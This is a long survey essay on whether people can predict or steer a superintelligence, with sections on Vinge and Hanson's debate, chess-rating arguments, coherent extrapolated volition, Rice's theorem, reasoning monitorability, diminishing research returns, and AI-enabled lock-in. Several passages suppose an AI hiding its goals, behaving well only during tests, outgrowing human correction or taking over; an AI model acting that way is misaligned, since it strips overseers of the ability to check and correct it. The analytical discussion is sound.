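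People may not have time to understand a superintelligence's reasoning. Someone who would need thirty years of study to follow it can't help a government that must approve the machine's plan within days. Hanson's partial answer is that groups of people already understand things that none of their members understand, and run systems too complex for any single person. A ministry could divide the plan among five hundred analysts. This works if analysts can judge each part separately, but a plan's effects may depend on how thousands of harmless parts fit together.

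Hanson's argument also requires someone to explain new concepts about minds to people. He sees little reason to think this couldn't be done, and he may be right, but the best available teacher might be the superintelligence itself, and people would learn what it chose to teach them. Hanson makes a good case that people could understand a superintelligence that wanted them to, or one they had years to study, but this doesn't extend to one that preferred to keep its plans secret.

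Hal Finney, who joined the discussion on the email list, expected people to be able to draw some simple conclusions about superhuman minds, even if the gap were as wide as the one between insects and people. Insects predict the few things about people that matter to them. A butterfly has no theory of human beings, but it flies away from large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. However, the butterfly's rule is reliable only while people behave as large animals always have, and it doesn't help when someone sprays the field. Cockroaches also show that a creature can predict enough to survive without being able to steer people's decisions.

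### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his position, saying that people would plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for some years, and that the resulting progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called this the mild form of his claim and said that his intuition still supported the strong form. But over the previous five or ten years, a more level-headed view like Hanson's had seemed more and more plausible to him.

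He described one kind of superhuman mind that people might understand fairly well. The self-aware part of a person is probably a small part of what goes on in the brain, and the rest supplies hunches and ideas without showing how it got them. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's, with far more going on underneath. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

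Such a creature would be easy to talk to but not necessarily easy to predict. If it ran a water company, it might say it had a bad feeling about a dam. It could describe its feelings and aims as well as any engineer, but it might be unable to explain what had caused the feeling. People would have to judge its hunches by how earlier ones had turned out.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found it hard to object to the new wording. He disputed the timing instead. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technology. But Vinge thought this much change was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson doubted on economic grounds that growth would speed up like that, and he wanted an argument for it. He did not get one that satisfied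 him, and on 16 September he gave up trying to hold a focused debate. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

That is a little unfair to Vinge, but the retreat matters. Vinge had written in his essay that at the singularity "our old models must be discarded". If the future only becomes harder to understand, the old models become less reliable, but people can keep using them with larger margins of error. Vinge also said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff, a slow transition that leaves people time to react. Hanson had asked him to rebuke admirers who told other people to stop trying. Anders Sandberg, another contributor, compared their attitude to ending an inquiry by calling something the will of God.

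### Predicting the win but not the moves

In 1998, the youngest commentator, Eliezer Yudkowsky, took a far more extreme position than Vinge. He thought almost nothing of the present world would survive the singularity, including the assumptions people use to reason about the future. He also advised against giving a machine any fixed goal, because he expected a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what is good. Bostrom rejected this view in the same debate. Yudkowsky later came to think instead that a machine would pursue whatever goals it had, good or bad.

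By 2008 Yudkowsky had found a way to describe what people can know about a mind superior to their own. Suppose an average club player plays chess against the world champion. He cannot predict the champion's moves, since anyone who always could would play just as well as the champion. But he can predict with great confidence that he will lose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's description of this as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

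Chess players can put numbers on it. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and if one player leads another by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings, the formula gives each player an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points raises it to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The result therefore gets easier to predict as the gap grows.

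A weaker player is very unlikely to predict every move a champion makes in a game. Even if he guesses each move correctly nine times in ten, his chance of getting all of them right in a forty-move game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. At a more realistic four times in ten, the chance is about one in eight quadrillion.

A player who chose his moves with dice would be as hard to predict from one move to the next as the champion, but he would lose nearly every game. The champion's moves are surprising because they are better than the ones you thought of, and they all serve the same goal.

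To predict the result, the club player has to know what the champion wants. If the champion is playing her six-year-old nephew on his birthday, she may well use her skill to lose convincingly, and a forecast based on ratings will pick the wrong winner. The goal of chess is written in the rules, but a superintelligence might have a goal that its builders misunderstood or that it had reason to hide. People could then be confident, given its great ability, that it would get what it wanted, without knowing what that was.

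People could know a superintelligence's goal without being able to predict how it would achieve it. You can predict that a chess champion will win, but not which pieces she will sacrifice. If someone tells a superintelligence to end a famine, it may be nearly certain that the famine will end, but some ways of ending it involve moving ten million people out of their homes, and those people have reason to care about the method. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks that the great majority of them are unsafe.

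### Steering by design

Steering a system means shaping its decisions through its design, its values or later correction, without choosing each one. For example, a homeowner who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees cannot predict exactly when the heating will come on next January, but can be fairly sure how warm the house will be.

In a 2013 paper on machines that modify themselves, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff apply this to minds more intelligent than their designers. They accept that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but they think people may be able to predict the consequences of running it by "inspecting its design", or choose between consequences by choosing between designs. The machine faces the same problem whenever it designs a successor. The successor will think of things the machine has not, so the machine must decide whether to approve it by judging its design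 rather than a list of its future actions.

The paper also explains why this is hard even in theory. Imagine a machine that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and that wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must establish that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But both machines use the same system of proof, so the first machine would in effect have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The machine can trust all the proofs of a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round the difficulty but no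 complete solution. An ordinary engineer doesn't need a proof that mathematics is sound before she approves a bridge, so the result is mostly a problem for machines that accept nothing less than proof. It still shows that the general idea of inspecting a design is far from a usable method.

Correction after the fact may be easier, at least for a while. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, one of the 1998 commentators, thought that superhuman minds would have to defend their physical necessities against an envious and outraged humanity, and that they could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else. A machine that needs a power station has a reason to cooperate with the people who run it. Vinge replied that such minds would soon have an infrastructure of their own. If he was right, people can correct a superintelligence only until it can do without them, and a slow transition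 would be valuable mainly because it gives them more time to do so.

### Steering by values: coherent extrapolated volition

Steering by values raises the problem of which values to choose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that builders should not write down their own values. He starts with a person who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and still hands over box A has not given the person what he wants. Yudkowsky calls the wish behind the mistaken request the person's "volition".

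He then extends this from one mistake to all of them. The machine would extrapolate, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict, which is what Yudkowsky means by "coherent". He wanted this partly to stop the builders from making their own moral opinions permanent. If citizens of ancient Athens had given a superintelligence their values directly, it might still be defending slavery today, but it might not if they had instead asked it what they would want with fuller information and longer reflection.

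Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, a forecaster predicts the future from the builders' values. Builders who use coherent extrapolated volition to steer a superintelligence deliberately give up that forecast, because they choose a procedure without knowing its answer. They are like people who appoint a judge they trust to be honest without knowing the verdict.

This also makes mistakes very hard to detect. Suppose the machine predicts that wiser and better-informed people would want to abolish cities. The prediction might be correct, or it might result from a programming error. Ordinary people can't tell by consulting their own wishes, because the machine's task is to work out what they would want if they were wiser and knew more. They could check the procedure on small cases, such as whether people who had learned more about a local dispute came to want what the machine had predicted. But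 nobody can run that test on all of humanity after centuries of reflection.

Human wishes may also mostly fail to agree even after extrapolation, which would leave the machine with little to do. Two people can learn the same facts, think about them for a hundred years and still disagree about whether a quiet life is better than an adventurous one. The wiser version of a person may also have changed so much that its wishes are no longer that person's, as Vinge feared would happen over very long lives. The proposal is most useful as an example of how people could steer a superintelligence without foreseeing each result. People would still be the source of its decisions, but only in a weak sense, because they would not make the decisions themselves.

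### Yampolskiy's proof and the limits of computation

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

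This argument is much the same as the one about the champion's moves. It is convincing about predicting every decision, but it doesn't rule out predicting some. A weak player can often see that a grandmaster will recapture when his queen is taken. Similarly, people would want to know that the machine won't poison the water supply, and they could be right about that without predicting anything else. The proof also doesn't account for people with tools. Someone who ran an exact copy of the machine on a sealed computer could read off its decisions without being clever, although the copy would be a second superintelligence and could also be dangerous.

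Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that unpredictability limits how good predictions can be but still allows predictions that are better than chance. His examples are programs for chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose developers did not know what the programs would do at each turn but knew they would try to win. He concludes that people will never make AI completely safe but can still make it safer. He also confidently predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on certain intermediate goals, whatever their final goals are. If he is right about this, people already know something important about how a superintelligence would behave.

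He also draws support from computability theory, the study of what computers can work out in principle. The best-known result here, a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no single method can decide for every program whether that program will ever show a given kind of behaviour.

No checker can examine every program and always correctly answer "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose one existed. You could then write a program that first runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker answers "safe", the program does something unsafe, and if it answers "unsafe", the program stops. Either way, the checker's answer is wrong.

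But builders only need a checker that is right about the program they intend to run. The checker can be allowed a third answer, "don't know", and the builders can throw away every design that gets it. The trick then no longer works, because the checker can answer "don't know" to the awkward program without being wrong. In the same way, a building inspector can refuse a permit when he can't follow the architect's drawings, so he doesn't have to be able to judge every possible building.

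Rice's theorem does not prevent engineers from proving how a particular program behaves. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They could do it because the program was small, about 8,700 lines of code, and they had designed it with the proof in mind.

There are better reasons for pessimism than the theorem. A proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has written one for "does not harm people". Companies also build today's AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers in a large network until the results are good, rather than by writing code line by line, and the finished network comes with no explanation of why it works. Vinge partly expected this in 1998, when he suggested that it would be a sign of the coming singularity if engineers of very large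 systems moved from deterministic programs to methods closer to biology. He thought such systems might be more reliable. But they are harder to inspect, and a company that insisted on a design it could check might lose to a competitor that didn't.

Yampolskiy also cites a result that bears on both sides. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out in detail what they will do is to run them step by step. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one ignores the small details and describes only the large-scale behaviour. As in the chess argument, the outcome is easier to predict than the steps. But this helps only if the things people care about are visible on the large scale. For example, someone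 could correctly forecast that the economy will grow without knowing whether a particular town will survive.

### Reading and repairing the models of 2026

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can try to see what a model is about to do by reading it. Researchers call how well this works "monitorability". A model is highly monitorable if someone who reads its reasoning can usually tell when it is about to break a rule. This method is crude, but it requires no theory of how the network works.

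In 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. That is a bad sign for people who hope to steer more capable systems by reading their thoughts. Vinge imagined a similar case, a mind with very good intuition whose conscious part people could follow while the important work happened out of sight. But a change in one company's model is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Written reasoning is also only one thing to inspect, and it was always luck that models did so much of their thinking in a language people can read. People who lose it can still test what a model does, but they will have more trouble catching one that behaves well only during tests.

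A study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in the same year was more encouraging. In it, automated researchers, which are AI systems that do research themselves, mitigated ten alignment failures, or cases in which a model behaves in a way its developers did not want. If such systems can find remedies, the number of people able to correct AI need not limit how much of it gets corrected, and the automated researchers may improve along with the models they repair.

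However, a list of ten failures contains only failures that someone has recognised. With systems near the human level, people can usually see whether a remedy has stopped the bad behaviour. With a system far above that level, they might have to rely on the automated researchers to tell them both that something was wrong and that it had been fixed. They would then depend on Good's condition from 1965, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

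## From 1999: objections to treating the singularity as the end of progress

In the summer of 1989, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that history might be over. Like Hegel and Marx, he used "history" to mean the development of political and economic institutions from one form to a better one, and he thought this development had reached its last stage. Communism was failing, and liberal democracy had no serious rival left. Fukuyama (1989), in *Have we reached the end of history?*, called this the "end point of mankind's ideological evolution". He expected wars, elections and inventions to continue, but he thought nobody would find a better kind of government.

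A book followed in 1992. Citizendium's *The End of History and the Last Man*, an encyclopaedia article on it, gives the two forces that Fukuyama thought were pushing societies towards democracy as "the logic of modern science" and the "struggle for recognition". A country that neglects science becomes poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so countries tend to end up with similar economies. People also want others to recognise their worth, and a democracy recognises all its citizens equally. Fukuyama worried that comfortable, equal people might then get bored and look for something to fight about. (Stent, who also expected comfort to end progress, didn't think they would bother.)

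Science was therefore one cause of the end of history that Fukuyama described, but ten years later he decided that it was also the reason history had not ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* summarises his essay "Second Thoughts", in which he rejected critics' objections based on the economic crisis in Asia and the stalled reforms in Russia. The real flaw in his argument, he wrote, was that history can't end while natural science goes on. People judge political arrangements by how well they suit human nature, and biotechnology would soon allow people to change that nature. He saw the beginnings of this in drugs such as Ritalin and Prozac, and expected genetic engineering to produce "a new type of human being" within a few generations. In a version for The Independent, he said that only one of his hundreds of commentators had noticed the problem.

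The biologist E. O. Wilson replied that people would probably refuse on moral grounds to go beyond gene therapy and minor enhancement. Fukuyama hoped for something similar. *Our Posthuman Future* (Cromartie, 2002) quotes his view that "we are nowhere near the end of science". In a talk the same year, he called for people to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning human beings (Fukuyama, 2002, *Our Posthuman Future*).

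The 1999 argument is too broad as stated. Astronomers could discover galaxies forever without giving anyone a reason to change the voting system. The argument holds only if the science changes the people who live under a government or adds new kinds of participants. Superintelligent machines would be new participants. Elections work partly because each voter is one person who can't multiply before the vote, but a software mind could copy itself.

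The power to change human nature could also end political history much more firmly than the events of 1989 did. A government with that power could make its citizens approve of it. Nobody would then want or propose reforms, even while science kept advancing. So continued scientific progress is not enough to keep political history going, and may help to end it.

### The same question about the economy

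Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024), in *The End of History?*, ask what economic questions would remain after the singularity. Every economy must decide what to produce, how to produce it and for whom. They think a superintelligence could answer the first two questions, leaving distribution as the central problem. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that the "economic problem" might be solved within a hundred years and that people would then work fifteen hours a week. He was right that output would grow enormously, but the three economists point out that he said little about who would get it.

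They take their scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark, who described twelve possible outcomes in a book of 2017. In four of them people live alongside a superintelligence under tolerable conditions:

| Scenario | What the machine does | Are people in control? | Are people safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Runs society for people's good | No | Yes |
| Protector god | Helps people while staying mostly out of sight | Partly | Potentially |
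| Gatekeeper | Stops anyone from building another superintelligence | Partly | Potentially |
| Enslaved god | Works under the control of people | Yes | Potentially |

The higher a scenario is in the table, the more control people give up for safety. In the last scenario people are in control, but they could be a group of only eleven, so it may not be the best one for human freedom. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar borrow a distinction from the sociologist Anthony Giddens between resources that give power over things and those that give power over other people. A superintelligence would give both kinds of power. If a few owners controlled it, the three economists think an oppressive regime would be highly likely. Wages could also collapse, because nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines.

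They also doubt that liberal democracy would be the final form of government. China has grown rich without it, and a superintelligence might create institutions nobody has thought of yet. To counter economists who expect stagnation, they cite the economist Jakub Growiec, who argues that change is accelerating.

It is less clear that a machine could settle what to produce. Whether a town should build a concert hall or a swimming pool depends on what its inhabitants care about, and they may still disagree after hearing all the facts. Some things would also remain scarce whatever the machine produced, such as houses on a particular bay or seats on the council that instructs the machine. This economy might have little technology left to develop and most of its political arguments still ahead, whereas Fukuyama thought in 1989 that politics was settled and technology would continue to develop.

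### Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge

All these writers try to say where history is going. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no science could establish this. He gave a short argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
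3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

If he is right, no law of history lets anyone predict its last stage the way astronomers predict the next eclipse. The second step relies on the fact that predicting a discovery in full means making it. A physicist who had written down in 1900 what Einstein would publish in 1905 would already have had the theory of relativity. Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence has the same form, but it concerns predicting a smarter mind rather than a later discovery.

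Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ninety years and kill everyone. Even if their calculation is correct, they can't know that history will end then, because somebody may find a way to deflect the asteroid. If it were arriving tomorrow, they could be much more confident, because little new knowledge could make a difference by then. Popper's argument is therefore strongest against predictions of a distant end.

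However, people can often predict that somebody will find an answer without knowing the answer themselves. When biologists began to sequence the human genome in 1990, they planned to finish by 2005, although they didn't yet know the sequence, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. Similarly, someone who can't design a superhuman machine might reasonably predict that engineers will build one. Popper also allowed conditional predictions, of the form "if this happens, that will follow". Good's argument has this form, because it concerns what would happen if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine.

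The argument is stronger against claims that history must reach a certain point, such as Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology inevitably speeds up. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, compares Kurzweil with Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who both saw the universe as growing towards a goal, as an acorn grows into an oak. Bess objects that nobody could confirm or refute such a story without standing outside history and seeing all of it. He adds that the Cuban missile crisis nearly cut this development short. Bess is right that a cosmic purpose can't be tested, but Kurzweil also predicts dates, which people can check when they arrive.

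Popper distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He said that a trend such as population growth could continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Von Foerster published his population curve three years later. In a 2006 afterword, Fukuyama claimed only that certain forces should lead to more democracy at the end of the process than at the beginning, and denied that this was a rigid law like the Marxist one. This claim is about a trend, so Popper's argument doesn't refute it, but it is much weaker than the claim that history has ended.

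Popper doesn't show that progress will continue, either. If nobody can predict what people will discover, nobody can rule out a weapon that kills everyone. His argument is mainly about scientific knowledge, and it applies to political history through the effects of that knowledge.

### Deutsch's argument that explanations have no limit

The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can go on improving their explanations for ever. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and nobody can change the details much without losing the explanation. A myth in which a goddess's sadness causes winter could just as well use a god's anger. Science improves by replacing explanations that are easy to vary with ones that are hard to vary, and each new explanation raises problems that nobody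 could have stated before. Deutsch thinks that problems will always arise, but that people can solve any of them with the right knowledge, unless the laws of physics forbid a solution.

He also argues that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand, which goes further than Hanson's point about goldfish. Like Sullivan, he compares minds with computers, which differ in speed and memory but not in what they can eventually work out. He adds that people could improve their own speed and memory with technology. He concludes that superhuman minds cannot exist, only faster versions of the kind of thinking people already do. If he is right, there would be no reason for what Vinge calls the human era to end.

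In practice, people may still not have the time, which was also the problem with Hanson's argument. Improving their speed and memory would help, but it would also begin to turn them into Vinge's amplified humans. Deutsch's argument supports unlimited progress better than it supports a place for unaided people in that progress.

Important problems could run out even if problems in general never do. Mathematicians will never run out of theorems, but they could run out of theorems that change how anyone thinks. Deutsch would answer that nobody can tell beforehand which problems are dull, and the history of science supports him. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics were probably already established. X-rays, radioactivity and the electron followed within three years, and relativity within eleven.

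Deutsch extends his claim from science to morals and politics, where he thinks people can also find better explanations, though he doesn't claim this is inevitable. He describes most past societies as static because they survived by suppressing new ideas. Unlimited progress therefore requires people to be free to criticise what they have, and a takeover might remove that freedom.

### The view from inside

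In Hutter's account, outsiders watch a society of software minds speed up until they can no longer understand it. Hutter also asks what the minds themselves would notice. In the simplest case, they live in a simulated world that someone moves to computers a thousand times faster. They notice nothing, because their clocks and everything else in their world speed up as much as their thoughts do. If they can see outside, the outside world appears to slow down. If the computers speed up along the hyperbolic curve, an endless future for the minds fits into a finite time outside, so the minds never reach the singularity, even though outsiders can give its date.

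Faster computers do not necessarily make anyone more intelligent. If the extra computing power runs more minds instead of faster ones, each mind is as intelligent as before, although a larger society may invent more in a year. If it speeds up the minds but not their surroundings, they have more time to think about each thing they see, but they see fewer new things per hour of thought.

If the minds still cared about anything outside, they would be wrong to think that nothing had changed. A five-year drug trial on human patients would feel like five million years to a mind that runs a million times faster than a person. Mathematics and music inside might flourish, while medicine would seem to have stopped. The minds might also run out of one science because, as Hutter points out, isolated minds who knew the program that runs their world would already have a theory of everything.

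He also suggests that intelligence may have a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a best strategy, and nobody can play more intelligently than someone who follows it. Chess has one too, though finding it would take far too much computing. Hutter and a colleague defined intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it on a scale from 0 to 1. At the top is a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no real computer can run, so real machines can only get closer to it.

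Intelligence can't explode on this scale, but it can on a different one. If I is a machine's intelligence on the original scale, the new measure could be 1 / (1 − I). A machine that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 then goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and the new measure grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since the last tiny improvements probably don't make a machine infinitely more intelligent. But he adds that a small advantage can decide which competitor wins, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

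Reaching a maximum of intelligence would not by itself end progress, because even the best possible mind would still have to find out, for example, what is at the bottom of a particular ocean. Hutter's comparison concerns scientific and cultural progress as the minds experience it, but people outside could still lose the ability to foresee progress or to be its authors.

### Whether improvements become harder to find

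The growth objection is that the explosion won't happen, because each improvement in intelligence makes the next one harder to find. Hanson made it in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He thought that people usually make the easiest improvements first. People who imagine an engineer making herself 1% smarter, then using the extra intelligence to do it again a little faster, are assuming that the second 1% is as easy as the first. Schools teach the most useful ideas early, so a fifteenth year of education adds less to a student's abilities than a second one. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century, but did not accelerate. Computers made engineers much more capable, yet chips did not improve faster, because designing them had become harder too. Hanson also pointed out that making a calculation cheaper raises the economy's output once, rather than permanently raising its growth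 rate.

Thorstad has since collected figures on declining returns to research. For each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The careless fish near the surface are caught first, and even a cleverer fisherman has only the remaining fish to catch.

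He adds that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose nine-tenths of the work of building a better machine is thinking, and one-tenth is waiting for a factory. If the thinking becomes s times faster and the factory stays the same, the whole process becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times faster. With thinking ten times as fast, this is about 5.3. With thinking a thousand times as fast, it is 9.9, and it never reaches 10. There are also physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and packing in more of them makes chips hard to cool.

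Thorstad's last reason is that computer hardware has improved much faster than computers' performance at tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady gains.

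The chip figures also support the best reply to Thorstad. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became eighteen times less productive, but chip capacity kept doubling about every two years because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. Falling productivity slows growth only if research effort doesn't rise fast enough to make up for it. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems produced by research would do further research, so the effort would rise automatically. Thorstad mentions that some models of explosive growth already include the rule that ideas become harder to find.

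In 2010, David Chalmers gave the most careful argument for an intelligence explosion. He argued that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He expected human-level AI to arrive within centuries, and each step to follow unless something prevents it. His argument relied on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, so after 73 such generations intelligence would have grown a thousandfold.

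Everything depends on whether the 10% holds up. Suppose the first gain is 10%, but each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before:

| Size of each gain compared with the last | Highest level that intelligence approaches (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| The same | No limit |
| 99% | About 17,000 |
| 95% | About 7 |
| 90% | About 2.7 |

Thorstad is right that a small rate of decline adds up over many generations. But the second row also has diminishing returns, and it ends with a machine 17,000 times as intelligent as the first. So we would have to know how quickly improvements get harder for machines that design machines, not just that they do, and figures about drugs and wheat don't measure that.

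Chalmers's evidence is also weak. He observed that a fairly small difference in ability seemed to explain why Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence may not bring a greater ability to design intelligent systems.

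Bostrom's version makes a stronger assumption than proportionality. He sets the rate of a machine's improvement equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If a machine with intelligence I supplies effort in proportion to I, and the difficulty falls as 1/I, then I grows at a rate proportional to I². The result is a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Bostrom supports the falling difficulty by supposing that machines doubled in capacity every eighteen months with a roughly constant research effort. The effort behind chips was not constant, so the falling difficulty is badly supported.

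Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns could stop an intelligence explosion. According to Hutter, he and Chalmers both thought it more likely that people would not want to go through with it, in which case a human decision would prevent the singularity.

Hanson and Thorstad's strongest evidence against a singularity is that ordinary research is getting harder. Even if the growth objection succeeds, it doesn't show that progress will continue. It makes a sudden break less likely, but if ideas keep getting harder to find without limit, technical progress will eventually slow to a crawl, which is close to what Stent predicted.

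### Kurzweil's merger of people and machines

Kurzweil expects human progress to continue after the singularity. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a review of his latest book, quotes his claim that "each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". Kurzweil expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and the singularity to come by 2045. People would connect their brains to computers, gain far larger memories and stop dying of old age. On this view, the beings who make progress after the singularity are still people, or at least grew out of them.

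Sarosiek objects that life has meaning because it is fragile, and that a mind that can't die would have nothing to lose. But a woman who lived for five hundred years could still lose a friend, a language or the only copy of a symphony. Sarosiek's political objection is more serious. If thoughts pass through a network, a government or company that controls the network might be able to read them, and perhaps rewrite them. Citizens would then be more intelligent than ever but unable to want a different government. The genetic engineering that Fukuyama discussed raised the same danger.

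### How progress could really stop

Technical progress would end if there were nothing left to invent. Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it has nearly all the technological capabilities that physics allows. Physics doesn't allow everything, so such a state may well exist, and superintelligent engineers might reach it much sooner than people would. Hutter describes two similar limits. Computers stop improving when they are as efficient as matter permits, and stop spreading when no more matter is within reach.

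This would not happen on the day of the singularity. Nothing travels faster than light, so machines would need many tens of thousands of years to use up the matter of our galaxy. No one would know for certain that the last invention had been made either, as Michelson's remark suggests. And a mature civilisation could still make other kinds of progress. People who could cure every disease might still treat their animals badly, and might learn to treat them better. They could replace a bad constitution. Technological maturity doesn't complete mathematics, so they might also go on proving theorems.

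Moral and political progress would stop under lock-in, with or without technological maturity. Governments have often tried to make their values permanent. Imperial China examined candidates for office on the Confucian classics for many centuries, with interruptions, but abolished the examinations in 1905. Such arrangements end because founders die, successors interpret the rules differently, officials become disloyal or foreigners invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. A founder could store a mind that knew exactly what the rules meant, and later officials could consult it whenever they disagreed. Keeping many copies would protect it against errors and accidents. AI systems with the same values could serve as police and soldiers, and a world government would have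 no foreign enemies. The three thought such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

If the governments of 1900 had been able to make their voting laws permanent, women today would vote in national elections in New Zealand and almost nowhere else. This would not have required suppressing science. Physicists could still have discovered relativity, and doctors could still have developed antibiotics.

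Popper's argument doesn't exclude lock-in, because it applies only if new knowledge can change institutions, and lock-in prevents that. Deutsch thought that static societies eventually fail because they can't solve new problems. But a superintelligence might solve every new problem without reconsidering its values, so the failure of static societies is weak evidence that it would fail too.

Lock-in could happen if one power took over the world, or if several powers agreed by treaty to fix their values. Thorstad notes that a takeover is less likely if machines improve slowly, because rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react. If the growth objection is right, political progress is therefore safer from a takeover, but powers could agree to such a treaty however fast machines improve.

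### The comparison with religion

Critics often say that the singularity is a religious story in technical language. It has a date within the lifetime of many believers, a being of enormous power, an end to the old world and eternal life for people who are ready. Sarosiek calls Kurzweil's version a "secular eschatology", after the part of theology that deals with death, judgment and the end of the world. People friendly to the idea noticed the resemblance early. In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More saw the essence of Christian hopes for the apocalypse in it, and the novelist David Brin placed it in a long line of dreams about transcending the human condition, though he still thought a singularity very likely.

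He was not being inconsistent, because where a belief comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun in a single "primeval atom", and some physicists suspected that he had smuggled the creation story into cosmology. In 1965 two radio astronomers reported a faint glow of microwaves from all over the sky, which his theory could explain but its main rival could not. The microwaves were evidence for the theory regardless of its resemblance to Genesis.

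The resemblance is a reason to give little weight to the number and enthusiasm of believers. If people badly want to live for ever, many will believe in a machine that can make it happen, whether or not anyone can build it. A predicted date that falls just inside the forecaster's own life expectancy also deserves some suspicion. None of this affects the figures on chips or the arithmetic of diminishing returns. Sceptics may also be influenced by their wishes, since many people would prefer a future in which their own skills still matter.

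The comparison with religious stories is most useful for separating the idea of the machine, which comes from engineering, from the idea that history will end. Engineers can argue about whether anyone will build the machine and how fast it will improve. But in the religious stories, history ends because it has fulfilled its purpose, and no rate of improvement in computers could show that history has a purpose.

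## From 2023: the comparison of humans with children under a superior AI

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*, whose title presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Moravec expected people to profit from the machines' work for a time. Eventually the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, and humanity would fade away like an ageing parent. He did not consider this a disaster. Parents often hope their children will outdo them, and few expect to run their children's lives for ever.

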